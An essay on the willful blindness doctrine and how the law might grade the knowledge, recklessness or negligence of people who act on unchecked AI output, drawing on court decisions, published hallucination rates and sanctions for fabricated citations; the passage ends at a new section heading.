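# Willful blindness and blame for relying on unchecked AI output

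## How the law grades what a person knew

Willful blindness is a legal doctrine under which courts treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if that person had known it. Judges developed it in cases involving drug couriers, bank officers and landlords, some of whom could truthfully say they had never looked. Acting on an AI system's output without checking it is a much more common way of not looking. Many legal rules apply only to people who knew the relevant fact. Others apply to people who took a risk or were careless, and a few apply regardless of state of mind, so the legal consequences of using unchecked output depend heavily on what the user knew or suspected and how careful they were.

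Suppose an AI system drafts a report stating that the steel in a footbridge meets its load standard, and an engineer signs the report without opening any of the six laboratory test records it cites. One of the records does not exist, and the steel is too weak. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the engineer lied or made a mistake, because that depends on what she thought when she signed.

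The missing record is a hallucination, meaning false output that an AI system presents as fact. A hallucination can be a fabrication, like the court decisions that ChatGPT invented in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), or an inaccuracy, where the source exists but does not support the statement. The engineer is the user, the person who acts on an AI output or instructs an AI agent. Her firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations or services. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or product and supplies it to others. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending, paying or filing, rather than only producing text. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, also separates users from deployers and developers, and argues that agents make it more urgent to settle who answers for a harm.

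### The ladder of mental states

American lawyers take much of their vocabulary for grading what a person knew from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, drafted in 1962. The Code is not itself law anywhere. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to replace words like "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning, with four terms ranked from most to least culpable. New Jersey's criminal code (2022), for example, uses the four terms.

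Purpose is the highest level. The engineer acts purposely if her conscious aim is to deceive the client. The next level is knowledge, and she acts knowingly if she is aware that the record does not exist. Under the Code, she knowingly causes a result, such as a collapse, only if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. Few people who sign a bad report are that sure anyone will get hurt, though they may know that the report is false.

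Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who thinks that one of the records may be invented, but signs anyway to meet a deadline, is reckless if ignoring the risk is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person in her position would behave. She is negligent if the risk never occurred to her but should have. Because the Code deals with crimes, the failure to notice must also be gross. In an ordinary civil claim for damages, a lack of reasonable care is enough.

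Liability without fault ranks below negligence and applies regardless of what the person thought or how careful she was. The *Model Penal Code* allows it for petty offences and under statutes outside the Code where the legislature plainly intended it. It is more common in civil law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that anyone who directly infringes a patent is strictly liable. The engineer would be in much the same position if her contract guaranteed that the steel met the standard.

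Purpose and knowledge are subjective standards, which concern what this engineer had in mind. Negligence is an objective standard, which compares her with a reasonable engineer. Recklessness is partly subjective and partly objective, since she must have been aware of the risk, but a court measures her response to it against other people's conduct.

Under the Code, proof of a higher state of mind always satisfies a requirement of a lower one, and where a criminal statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough. Willful blindness therefore matters only where a rule requires knowledge. If recklessness is enough, a prosecutor who can show that the engineer had doubts about the record but signed it anyway has little need for the doctrine. Legislatures can also define knowledge to include recklessness, as Congress did with reckless disregard of the truth in the False Claims Act, the statute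 on fraud against the government.

The hard case falls between knowledge and recklessness. Suppose the engineer notices that the third record has an odd reference number, thinks the record is probably invented, and decides she would rather not find out. She does not know that the record is false, but her choice seems worse than taking a chance.

### The test and its wordings

The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the model jury instruction of the federal appeals court for the western states, gives the fullest statement of the test. Jurors may find that a defendant acted knowingly if he was aware of a high probability that the fact existed and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not do so if he actually believed the fact did not exist, or if he was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". Under the actual-belief exception, an engineer who really took all six records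 to be genuine is not willfully blind, however silly her belief, although she may well be negligent.

Awareness of a high probability is also subjective. The engineer must actually have noticed something wrong with the reference number, and it isn't enough that a sensible engineer would have. Judges don't give the willful blindness instruction to every jury. Under Ninth Circuit case law, the judge must first decide whether jurors could rationally find willful blindness even if they rejected the evidence of actual knowledge.

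Courts reached this wording slowly and have never entirely agreed on it. English judges recognised the idea in the 1860s. In 1882 an American trial judge told a jury that nobody can choose to ignore every means of finding out and then plead ignorance. The *Model Penal Code* turned the idea into a definition in section 2.02(7). Under that section, being aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, except when the person really believes the opposite. The text does not mention avoidance, although the drafters' commentary says the section was meant to deal with willful blindness.

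The leading American case, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976), rested almost entirely on the defendant's avoidance of knowledge. A stranger who gave his name only as Ray approached Jewell in a Tijuana bar and offered him $100 to drive a car across the border. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. Jewell testified that he did not know about the marijuana, but there was evidence that he knew of the compartment and had chosen not to look inside. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict if Jewell's ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The full appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four.

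Fourteen years later, in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), Judge Richard Posner considered what counts as avoiding the truth. A gambler named Janis had rented a house to members of a betting ring, who took bets there by telephone. The house was a short way down a side street from the road Janis took to work, and prosecutors argued that he could easily have driven past to see what his tenants were doing. Posner replied that failing to be curious is not avoidance. It would have been different if the house had been on the main road and Janis had changed his route for fear of what he would see. Because Janis had done nothing to avoid learning the truth, the trial judge should not have given the jury the willful blindness instruction, which lawyers call the "ostrich instruction", and Janis was entitled to a new trial.

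Posner accepted that a person can avoid knowledge without a physical act, through "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will", and gave the example of a man who resolutely refused to find out whether some scotch was stolen. This matters for people working at a screen, who have few physical ways to avoid learning something. It is also hard to apply, because an observer can't easily tell an effort of will from not bothering to find out. The Seventh Circuit has continued to require evidence of deliberate avoidance. In 2015, it found that the ostrich instruction was an error in the case of Roberto Macias, because nothing showed that he had actively avoided confirming a suspicion that he was working for a drug cartel (Chicago Daily Law Bulletin, 2015).

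The Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a civil case about deep fryers, supplied the version that lawyers now quote most. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer in a foreign market, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to confirm that its fryer infringed no patents, without telling him that it was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and reported no infringement. Pentalpha's president, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products for overseas markets usually lack US markings. The justices could think of no motive for not telling the lawyer about the copying other than to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability.

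Eight of the nine justices held that this was willful blindness, which requires the defendant both to believe subjectively that there is a high probability that the fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court rejected that test because deliberate indifference requires no active effort to stay ignorant, and a known risk falls short of a high probability.

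English and Canadian courts apply similar rules. According to *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, the leading English authority is *Westminster City Council v. Croyalgrange* (1986), where the House of Lords allowed courts to find knowledge on evidence that a defendant had deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious. In Canada, under *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985), a person is willfully blind if he sees the need for an inquiry but declines to make it because he does not want to know the answer.

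| Wording | Required belief | Required avoidance | Actual belief in the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code*, 1962 | High probability | None | Rules out knowledge |
| Ninth Circuit, *Jewell* jury instruction, 1976 | Not stated | A conscious purpose, as the sole cause of the ignorance | Not mentioned |
| Seventh Circuit, *Giovanetti*, 1990 | Strong suspicion | A physical act or an effort of will | Not mentioned |
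| Supreme Court, *Global-Tech*, 2011 | High probability | Deliberate actions | Not mentioned in the test |
| Ninth Circuit, current instruction | High probability | Deliberate avoidance | Rules out knowledge |

These differences can decide a case. The engineer who thinks the third record is probably invented, but signs without opening it, has knowledge under the literal wording of the Code. Under *Giovanetti* she does not, unless she had to suppress an urge to look. Her position under that decision would be worse if she had told the AI system to remove the reference numbers from the draft so that nobody could trace them. *Global-Tech*, which refers to "deliberate actions", seems similar to *Giovanetti*. But the Supreme Court also cited, as agreeing with its test, an Eighth Circuit decision that treated ignorance as deliberate when a defendant had been put on notice and intentionally failed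 to investigate. Leaving a suspicious record unopened could easily meet that description.

Simons (2022) criticizes the justices for glossing over significant disagreement here. He points out that neither the Code nor *United States v. Heredia*, the 2007 decision in which the Ninth Circuit revived and restated *Jewell*, requires proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth. The Ninth Circuit's commentary describes *Heredia* as requiring both suspicion and deliberate avoidance. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because the avoidance at issue in *Heredia* was a failure to investigate. A court that accepts such a failure as avoidance still nominally applies the second requirement, but makes it much easier to meet.

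### Why courts treat it as knowledge

Judges have given two justifications for the doctrine, and the Supreme Court repeated both. The moral justification is that people who shield themselves from the truth are just as culpable as people who know it. The other, which is closer to a claim about the mind, is that someone who knows enough to blind himself to direct proof in effect knows already. The majority in *Jewell* relied on both and added a practical worry that if only positive knowledge counted, deliberate ignorance would become a defence and drug traffickers would exploit it.

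Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, dissented in *Jewell*. He first objected that the doctrine favours knowledge gained by sight. Its classic example is an innkeeper who arranges never to enter his back room, where he believes people are gambling. But people also know things by inference, so the innkeeper may already know about the gambling. Our engineer might likewise know that a record is fake from its date, which falls after the laboratory closed, without opening the file. Kennedy's more serious objection was that when a statute requires knowledge, judges may not substitute another state of mind just because they find it equally blameworthy.

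Kennedy then identified three defects in the instruction given to the *Jewell* jury. First, it did not require the defendant to be aware of a high probability that he was carrying drugs. A child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may firmly intend to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Second, the instruction did not mention what the defendant actually believed, so jurors might have convicted Jewell because a reasonable man would have searched the car. Third, it allowed jurors to convict a man they had found to be truly ignorant. Kennedy thought that awareness of a high probability should define knowledge, never be an alternative to it.

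The two sides disagreed less than their heated argument suggests. Both quoted section 2.02(7) with approval, and Kennedy conceded that a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell on this evidence. They disagreed about whether a purpose to avoid the truth can substitute for a belief about it. Kennedy's view has largely prevailed. The Supreme Court's test includes his high-probability requirement, and the Ninth Circuit's current instruction also includes his actual-belief exception.

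Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was still unpersuaded in 2011, when he cast the only dissenting vote in *Global-Tech*. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and he thought the doctrine unnecessary because jurors may infer real knowledge from a defendant's efforts to avoid evidence. The majority in *Jewell* had argued that some couriers really do not know what they are carrying, and that without the doctrine, a jury that believed them could convict only by ignoring the law. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Global-Tech* was the first case in which the Supreme Court held that proof of willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could affect every federal crime that requires knowledge. Kennedy objected that the Court had taken this step in a patent case, without hearing from criminal defence lawyers.

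### Is it knowledge under another name?

*Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), by the philosophers Husak and Callender, is the most careful examination of the claim that willfully blind people in effect know. In their example, Smith has found a gem and correctly believes that it is a diamond, but his only evidence is that it looks and feels like one and that most of his friends agree. No jeweller is available, so Smith believes it is a diamond but does not know. Jones has the same belief about his own gem, based on the same evidence. He also has a ruby and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but he declines to run the test because he does not want to find out. If Smith's evidence falls short of knowledge, so does Jones's, because refusing to run the test gives Jones no more evidence than Smith has.

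The argument seems right, within the limits Husak and Callender set for it. Many willfully blind people do know, because they already have plenty of evidence, often the evidence that made them afraid to look. The rest do not know, so the first justification fails for them and only the moral one remains. Husak and Callender regard convicting these people as a breach of the principle of legality, the rule that the state may punish only what the law has already made criminal. That objection is much weaker where a legislature has enacted the Code's definition of knowledge, though they do not think a new statute solves every problem.

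Husak and Callender also reject the high-probability requirement, but their argument here is more open to question. A foreigner offers two American tourists $100 each to carry a suitcase home and will not tell them what it contains. They refuse. He then offers them one suitcase each and assures them that one of the two is empty, and both accept. Each now faces at most an even chance of carrying drugs. With three tourists and two empty cases, the chance drops to one in three, and each tourist would, if anything, believe his own case contained no drugs. Husak and Callender think that anyone who would convict a tourist for taking the original offer would also convict the one caught with the drugs here, so what matters must be suspicion, not probability. They accept that a sufficiently low probability would make the suspicion unwarranted. But a judge who follows *Global-Tech* would most likely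 call these tourists reckless, since knowingly taking a one-in-three chance is close to the textbook case of running a risk. The example shows that the foreigner's trick is nasty more clearly than it shows that the tourists' state of mind is equivalent to knowing.

Instead of probability, Husak and Callender propose three conditions in addition to suspicion. The person must have good reason for the suspicion, so paranoia does not count. The person must have a reliable, quick and ordinary way to learn the truth. And the person must want to stay ignorant in order to have a defence if caught; laziness, stupidity or a lack of curiosity is not enough. An engineer who leaves six records unopened will usually meet the second condition, since opening a file is quick and ordinary. Most people in her position would be acquitted because they would not meet the third. Since *Heredia*, the Ninth Circuit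 has not required the government to prove that motive.

### Is it as bad as knowledge?

The moral claim, which philosophers call the equal culpability thesis, is easy to accept in Pentalpha's case but harder to accept as a general rule. In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Kennedy asked whether a lawyer who knowingly arranges for perjury is no more culpable than one who avoids learning that a client on trial for a shooting is lying when he denies being the gunman. He cited the legal philosophers Deborah Hellman and David Luban, the latter for a 1999 article, *Contrived Ignorance*, to support the idea that how culpable a person is for staying blind may depend on their reasons.

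A person's reasons for not checking do seem to change the verdict. In *Heredia*, the Ninth Circuit said that a trial judge could have told jurors to acquit if the defendant had failed to investigate because she feared for her safety. Someone who suspects that there are drugs in a car, but is afraid of what the owners will do if she searches it, is less blameworthy than a courier who knows and does not care. Or suppose that our engineer cannot face opening the third record, but would have withdrawn the report at once if she had seen that it was fake. She has shown a willingness to risk certifying weak steel, while a colleague who sees that the record is fake and signs anyway has shown a willingness to certify it. What she did is still bad, and her scruples do not make the people on the footbridge any safer, but recklessness seems the better name for it.

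Sometimes the person who knows less seems more to blame. A senior partner might forbid the staff to keep source files so that he can sign any number of doubtful reports with an excuse ready for each. An engineer might know that one record is false and sign anyway, ashamed and under pressure from her boss. The partner knows less about any single report, but he seems worse because he has decided in advance to go ahead whatever the truth is, and has made himself harder to catch. Posner made a similar point in *Giovanetti* when he said that a landlord who took the long way to work to avoid proof of gambling would show how badly he wanted the gambling to succeed.

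If deliberate ignorance is sometimes better than knowledge and sometimes worse, the equal culpability thesis cannot hold in every case. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch draws that conclusion in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), arguing that the broad version adopted by many courts covers too many people. He also rejects the narrower versions by Husak, Luban and Hellman, and bases his own on a duty of reasonable investigation. In his later book *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), he openly treats the doctrine as a pretence, in which courts attribute knowledge to people who were actually ignorant, and looks for the principle that could justify it. According to Webster's summary in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, Sarch's answer is that, other things being equal, a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one if she is culpable enough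 for breaching her duty to inform herself. This answer rests on a view of culpability as too little regard for the interests that the criminal law protects.

A duty to investigate fits professional work better than a rule about motive. People often avoid the truth for reasons unrelated to a future trial, such as avoiding an awkward conversation with a client, and a rule limited to people preparing a defence would miss them. The duty also explains why the engineer seems worse than a holidaymaker who does not unwrap a present. She signs to tell other people that somebody competent has checked, and they will walk on the bridge because of it. But the duty brings an objective standard back into a doctrine that courts have tried to keep subjective. How much investigation is reasonable depends on what careful engineers do, which is the question a court asks about negligence. Sarch's version still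 requires willful ignorance to begin with, so it does not cover an engineer who never doubted the records. But jurors who hear a good deal about what she ought to have checked may struggle to separate that from what she suspected, which was Kennedy's fear about the jury in *Jewell*.

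## When a known error rate becomes suspicion of a particular output

Almost everyone who uses AI systems knows that they make mistakes. The engineer who signed the footbridge report would admit that she knew this too, but that would not help a prosecutor much. Under *Global-Tech*, she must have believed that a particular fact was highly probable, such as that the third record was invented. Someone can know that a tool sometimes invents records and still expect a particular record to be genuine, just as drivers know that brakes fail and still expect theirs to work.

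Neither the *Model Penal Code* nor the Supreme Court gave a figure for "high probability", but the phrase can hardly mean less than an even chance. So if a user knows that a tool is wrong most of the time, that general knowledge may be enough, but if the tool is usually right, something has to make her doubt the particular output.

### What the error rates measure

Published rates fall on both sides of that line. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites research in which general-purpose language models gave wrong answers to between 58% and 82% of case-law questions. Commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33%. The lower range comes from Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, who ran their queries in 2024. Its percentages are shares of all queries, so even the worse tool gave a false or unsupported answer to only about a third of them.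 The other two-thirds did not necessarily get sound answers, since a tool can also decline to answer or answer incompletely. These figures are out of date after two years of new models, but courts still use them. According to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*, by the Law Offices of Timothy Bowles, the Ninth Circuit quoted both ranges in *LNU v. Blanche*, a decision sanctioning lawyers for false citations.

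A newer and widely quoted figure measures something else. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 hard factual questions in law, health, engineering and other fields. The model has no search tool or documents and is told to answer only if it is confident. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer or got partly right. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the test, reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. So Astra gave a wrong answer to about half of the questions it did not get fully right, which is different from half of all its answers being wrong.

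A model's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% accuracy and a score of 43 on the test's main index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model therefore got 24% of all the questions wrong. That is about 73% of the questions it did not get right (33% of the total), which is its hallucination rate, and about a quarter of the answers it gave. Someone who has an answer from the model needs the last figure.

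A hallucination rate is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for one model. Those figures cannot both be shares of the same total. A prosecutor who told a jury that the model's answers were 88% likely to be false would roughly double the true figure.

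None of these numbers is the error rate for an engineer asking about steel with a search tool switched on. Williams argues that nobody has the evidence users need for legal work. Existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at one moment, but not how serious the failures were or how easily a reader could catch them. A user can learn from an error rate what to expect before she sees the output, so Williams goes too far in arguing that a generated document is a particular piece of writing, not a sample, and that statistics therefore do not apply to it. Once the user is looking at a record, however, its own features matter more than the rate.

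### What makes one output suspect

Sometimes the output is absurd. In National Magazine's *Law professor gives Lexis AI a failing grade* (2024), Perrin, a Canadian law professor, described asking Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, to draft a motion to the Supreme Court of Canada. The response referred to "Section 15.07 of the Canada Legislation", which does not exist. A Canadian lawyer could hardly think that was probably genuine, but a layman might. Because awareness is subjective, the same output can alert one user and not another.

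A failed search is better evidence that a source does not exist if the user looked in a place that should hold it. A case missing from a complete legal database probably does not exist, but a laboratory record may exist without appearing on the open web.

An opponent's objection is easier to prove than either, because it has a date and a recipient. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which opposing counsel alerted the court to 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations in one brief. Judge Failla ordered Steven Feldman, the lawyer who had filed it, to explain himself. The judge wrote that his response itself appeared to be the work of generative AI, and it contained more false citations. After the objection, Feldman had every reason to doubt the original 13. The new false citations came later, but he had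 also learned from the objection that his method had just failed many times in a single brief.

A notice that AI can make mistakes appears under true and false answers alike, so it gives the user no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A warning attached only to some outputs can give such a reason. In Legal IT Insider's *Canadian law professor gives Lexis+ AI "a failing grade"*, a LexisNexis representative said that the product recommends further review of any citation without a hyperlink. The company maintained that linked citations are free of hallucinations.

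Suppose the tool produces 100 citations, five of them fabricated, and 90 of the 100 have links. If LexisNexis is right that linked citations are not fabricated, all five fabrications are among the ten without links, so a missing link raises the chance of fabrication from 5% to 50%. Perrin worked out what the links meant by using the tool, and Legal IT Insider's *Professor Perrin and Lexis+ AI* quotes him saying he learned to notice when one was missing. A user who has learned this may well suspect a particular citation when its link is missing, whereas other users have only the general knowledge that the tool sometimes fabricates citations.

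### Flowz Digital v. Dalal

A federal case in California shows that a warning or a good brand may matter little when the court applies an objective standard. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld required anyone who used generative AI in a filing to disclose it and certify that they had verified the output. The lawyer for Flowz Digital filed a brief without doing either. After noticing possible errors, Blumenfeld ordered him to disclose any AI use, and the lawyer admitted using a tool early in drafting.

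In his 5 May order in *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal* (2025), Judge Blumenfeld of the US District Court for the Central District of California questioned three of a lawyer's citations. Two were to real cases that seemed to have little to do with the argument, and one of those cases did not discuss the distinction for which the lawyer had cited it. Blumenfeld could not find the third case, *Shell Petroleum N.V. v. Republic of Costa Rica*, despite several searches, and told the lawyer to attach a copy.

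The cited case was fake. The lawyer argued that he had used Lexis+ AI, from a well-known provider, and had believed in good faith that his authorities were accurate (Rodriguez, 2026, *Harboring No Hallucinations*). According to Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, he also quoted LexisNexis's marketing of "hallucination-free legal citations". Judge Blumenfeld replied that good faith use of an AI tool "is no excuse", even if the platform is reputable, and pointed out that LexisNexis itself told users always to review a citation that came without a link. He imposed a fine and ordered the lawyer to notify his state bar.

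Blumenfeld was deciding whether the lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry, so the lawyer's sincere belief in the tool could not excuse him. In a willful blindness case, that belief would be a complete defence under the actual-belief exception. The tool's marketing would help to prove it, since eight days before the sanction LexisNexis (2025) still described Lexis+ AI as engineered to prevent the consequences of misused AI. In August, LexisNexis (2025) advised users to trust only linked citations and to verify even those. A prosecutor relying on that warning would have to show that *Shell Petroleum* had no link, that the lawyer noticed, and that he understood what the missing link meant.

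### One false answer, or one among twenty

A user may have no reason to suspect any particular answer and still have good reason to think that at least one is wrong. Suppose the engineer's next report relies on 20 unchecked AI answers, each with an independent 17% chance of being wrong. Each answer is 83% likely to be right, so the chance that all 20 are right is 0.83 to the power of 20, or about 2%. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 98%.

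| Error rate per answer | Chance of at least one error in 20 | Answers needed to make an error more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Over 99.9% | 2 |
| 17% | 98% | 4 |
| 1% | 18% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 693 |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that gets one question on a topic wrong may get others wrong too. If the answers were always either all right or all wrong, the chance of an error in the report would be only 17%. With less extreme clustering, it would be between 17% and 98%.

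The engineer can therefore believe each answer and also believe that the report contains a mistake. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the author who stands by every sentence of a book but apologises in the preface for the errors that must remain. Which belief matters in court depends on which fact the charge requires the defendant to have known. If prosecutors charge the engineer with submitting one particular false record, her belief about the whole batch is not a belief about that record. If they charge her with falsely certifying that every record is genuine, the relevant fact is that at least one is not, and a belief that this is 98% likely would satisfy any version of the test.

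Husak and Callender's suitcase example helps explain the difference. Their tourists shared out two suitcases, knowing that one was empty and the other held drugs. If one of them had taken both, he would have known that he was carrying drugs, though not in which case. An engineer who vouches for the whole report is like the tourist with both suitcases. Lawyers in New York can be in a similar position. Williams describes a model court rule that applies where a judge adopts it. The rule requires filers to ensure that AI-assisted documents contain no fabricated material, and their signatures certify that they carried out the review.

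Courts should be wary of taking this argument very far. Anyone who writes a thousand-page report can be sure that it contains a mistake, but it would be strange to call every such writer a liar. A contractor who digs a long tunnel may be nearly certain that somebody will get hurt, but we would not normally say that he knowingly injured the worker who was hurt. The argument is most convincing when someone has expressly vouched for every item and knows that the error rate is far above that of ordinary careful work.

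She must also actually believe that an error is highly probable. Many people who know of a 17% error rate have never worked out that 20 answers then have a 98% chance of containing at least one error, and a court can't assume they knew this just because it is easy to calculate. An engineer whose last five reports all came back with invented records can believe that the next one probably contains them too without calculating anything.

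### The same figures under negligence and recklessness

Negligence does not depend on what the user believed. A common test of whether a precaution was reasonable, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, is to compare its cost with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour spends five minutes looking up each of 20 citations, the check costs $500.

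The legal fees and costs that courts have ordered lawyers to pay over false citations can serve as an estimate of the harm. The awards Rodriguez lists range from $1,485 to $85,567.75, and several are around $5,000. If a brief with at least one false citation does $5,000 of damage, the expected loss from not checking is about $4,900 when each citation has a 17% chance of being wrong, and about $900 when the chance is 1%. Checking is worth it until the error rate falls to about 0.5%. These estimates favor checking, because they assume that a quick check catches every error and that every error does harm.

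The lawyer's own incentive to check is weaker. The fines Rodriguez found ranged from $250 to $7,500, and a $250 fine is less than the cost of the check even if the lawyer is certain to be caught. Rodriguez argues that current sanctions have failed as a deterrent.

A five-minute search will catch a fabricated case but will often miss a real one that does not support the argument. According to the Bowles firm's account of *LNU v. Blanche*, a lawyer must "read and reason", not just confirm that a case exists. If reading takes half an hour per case, the cost rises to $3,000. That is still worthwhile at a 17% error rate, but not at 1% if only $5,000 is at stake. Usually the stakes also include the client's case and the court's ability to trust what lawyers file. For the footbridge, where a false record could lead to deaths, opening six files is worthwhile at almost any plausible error rate.

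The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which Williams discusses, gives lawyers similar but less numerical advice. It says they should match their checking to the tool and the task, and may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Many cases don't require such fine judgments about how much to check. In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California described a dispute over apparently AI-generated citations as fundamentally about a "simple failure to check".

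Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, but the risk can be well below an even chance. A 17% chance is about the chance that a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded will fire. Someone who points that revolver at another person and pulls the trigger once can honestly say he thought it probably wouldn't fire. He therefore didn't know that it would, but he is plainly reckless. General knowledge that AI makes mistakes can likewise make a user reckless, if she has it in mind when she signs and the stakes are high enough. The risk is also harder to justify because checking is easy.

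Judges have used the word "reckless" in such cases. Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Attorney's 'Reckless' AI Use Demands Sanctions* (2025) covers an order by Judge Amit Mehta against a lawyer who had relied exclusively on an AI tool. Charlotin reports that in *Versant Funding v. Teras*, a Florida court found reckless disregard of lawyers' duties but no bad faith. One of the two lawyers had never used AI for legal work before, and the other signed without checking. Neither ruling required proof that a lawyer thought a citation was probably false.

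Some users don't even know that AI tools make errors. A California lawyer named Mostafavi wrote his own appeal brief, ran it through ChatGPT to improve the prose, and filed it without reading the result. He said he had not known that the tool might add citations or make things up, according to Datamation's *California Judge Slaps Lawyer with $10,000 Fine for ChatGPT-Generated Brief*. If that was true, he was not reckless under the *Model Penal Code*, because he was not aware of the risk. He could still have been negligent, and he had to pay the $10,000 fine.

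### Whether fabrication is foreseeable

Some lawyers have argued in their defence that they could not have foreseen that an AI system would invent cases. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, reply that fabrication is a predictable result of how language models work. They analyse a miniature model with a single attention head, which sets how much weight each earlier piece of text receives. The model handles four kinds of content, each represented by a vector (a short list of numbers): neutral facts, correct law, an unsettled legal question and falsehood. At each step, it takes a weighted average of the vectors so far and produces the kind of content that scores highest against that average.

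Given a prompt based on *Mata v. Avianca*, the miniature model produces two neutral facts, six pieces of correct law and then a falsehood. At the switch, falsehood scores 0.477 and correct law scores 0.472. The model is deterministic, so anyone who knew the vectors could calculate when the switch would come. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that a run of good output can be dangerous, because a lawyer who checks the opening paragraphs may relax just before the fabrication.

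The arithmetic is right, but the choice of vectors guarantees the result. Correct law is (0.8, 0, 0) and falsehood is (0.9, 0.5, 0). Against a long run of correct law, falsehood scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while correct law scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. As the model writes more correct law, falsehood fits better, until the model switches to it. If the 0.9 were 0.7, the switch would never happen.

Restrepo and colleagues also argue that the unsettled question destabilises the model, but in their example it delays the switch. Without the question's two pieces in the text, the model switches to falsehood after four pieces of correct law instead of six. They acknowledge that the model is a deliberate simplification of systems with billions of parameters. It shows that abrupt switches are possible in such a mechanism, but not that they explain the fake cases in *Mata*.

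Even a complete theory of fabrication would not by itself establish willful blindness. What a reasonable person would foresee is a question of negligence, and a lawyer using ChatGPT cannot calculate which sentence will be false. If she could, and did, she would have the suspicion of a particular output that general knowledge does not provide. Negligence does not require a physical theory, because experience already shows that fabrication is foreseeable. Charlotin's database had 1,502 cases by 29 May 2026. Restrepo and colleagues accept that courts do not need their theory to punish unverified filings, and that failing to verify does not automatically lead to sanctions. For the second point they cite *United States v. Cohen*, where the court did not find bad faith.

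Their warning about spot checks is sound whatever the mechanism. If one of 20 citations is fake and a lawyer checks five at random, she has only a 25% chance of finding it. If all five are genuine, she may still become convinced that the rest are too. That belief would help her against an accusation of willful blindness, though not necessarily against one of negligence.

### Why better tools make suspicion harder to prove

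A lawyer who knew that a general chatbot got most case-law questions wrong could be aware of a high probability of error without any further clue. At a 17% error rate, a prosecutor needs either a clue about one output or a charge that covers several together. At a 1% error rate, even 20 answers together are probably all correct. Lower error rates prevent a great deal of harm, but a user who relies on one of the remaining false answers is less likely to have suspected it.

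The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that as AI tools write more fluently and confidently, they become more attractive to use and their mistakes harder to notice. Haber also claims that errors become more frequent as models improve, but supports this with a newspaper report from May 2025. GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample, with a far lower hallucination rate than its predecessor and accuracy four points higher. The argument about fluency does not depend on errors becoming more common. A user can sincerely believe a rare mistake when it appears in polished prose from a tool that has been right for months.

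These improvements affect negligence less, because a check that takes minutes can be reasonable even when errors are rare. But a tool's good record can justify checking less, as Opinion 512 allows. To prove that the user of a very reliable tool was willfully blind, a prosecutor will usually need evidence that the user noticed something wrong with the particular output, such as a missing link or an odd reference number.

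## When failing to check is a decision not to know

An odd reference number may make an engineer suspect that a record is false, but she is willfully blind only if she deliberately avoids finding out. In office work, that usually means signing without opening the file. Someone who leaves a file closed because she fears what is in it looks just like someone who forgot to open it, so judges have to infer which it was from what she knew before signing and how she behaved after someone complained.

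### Two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*

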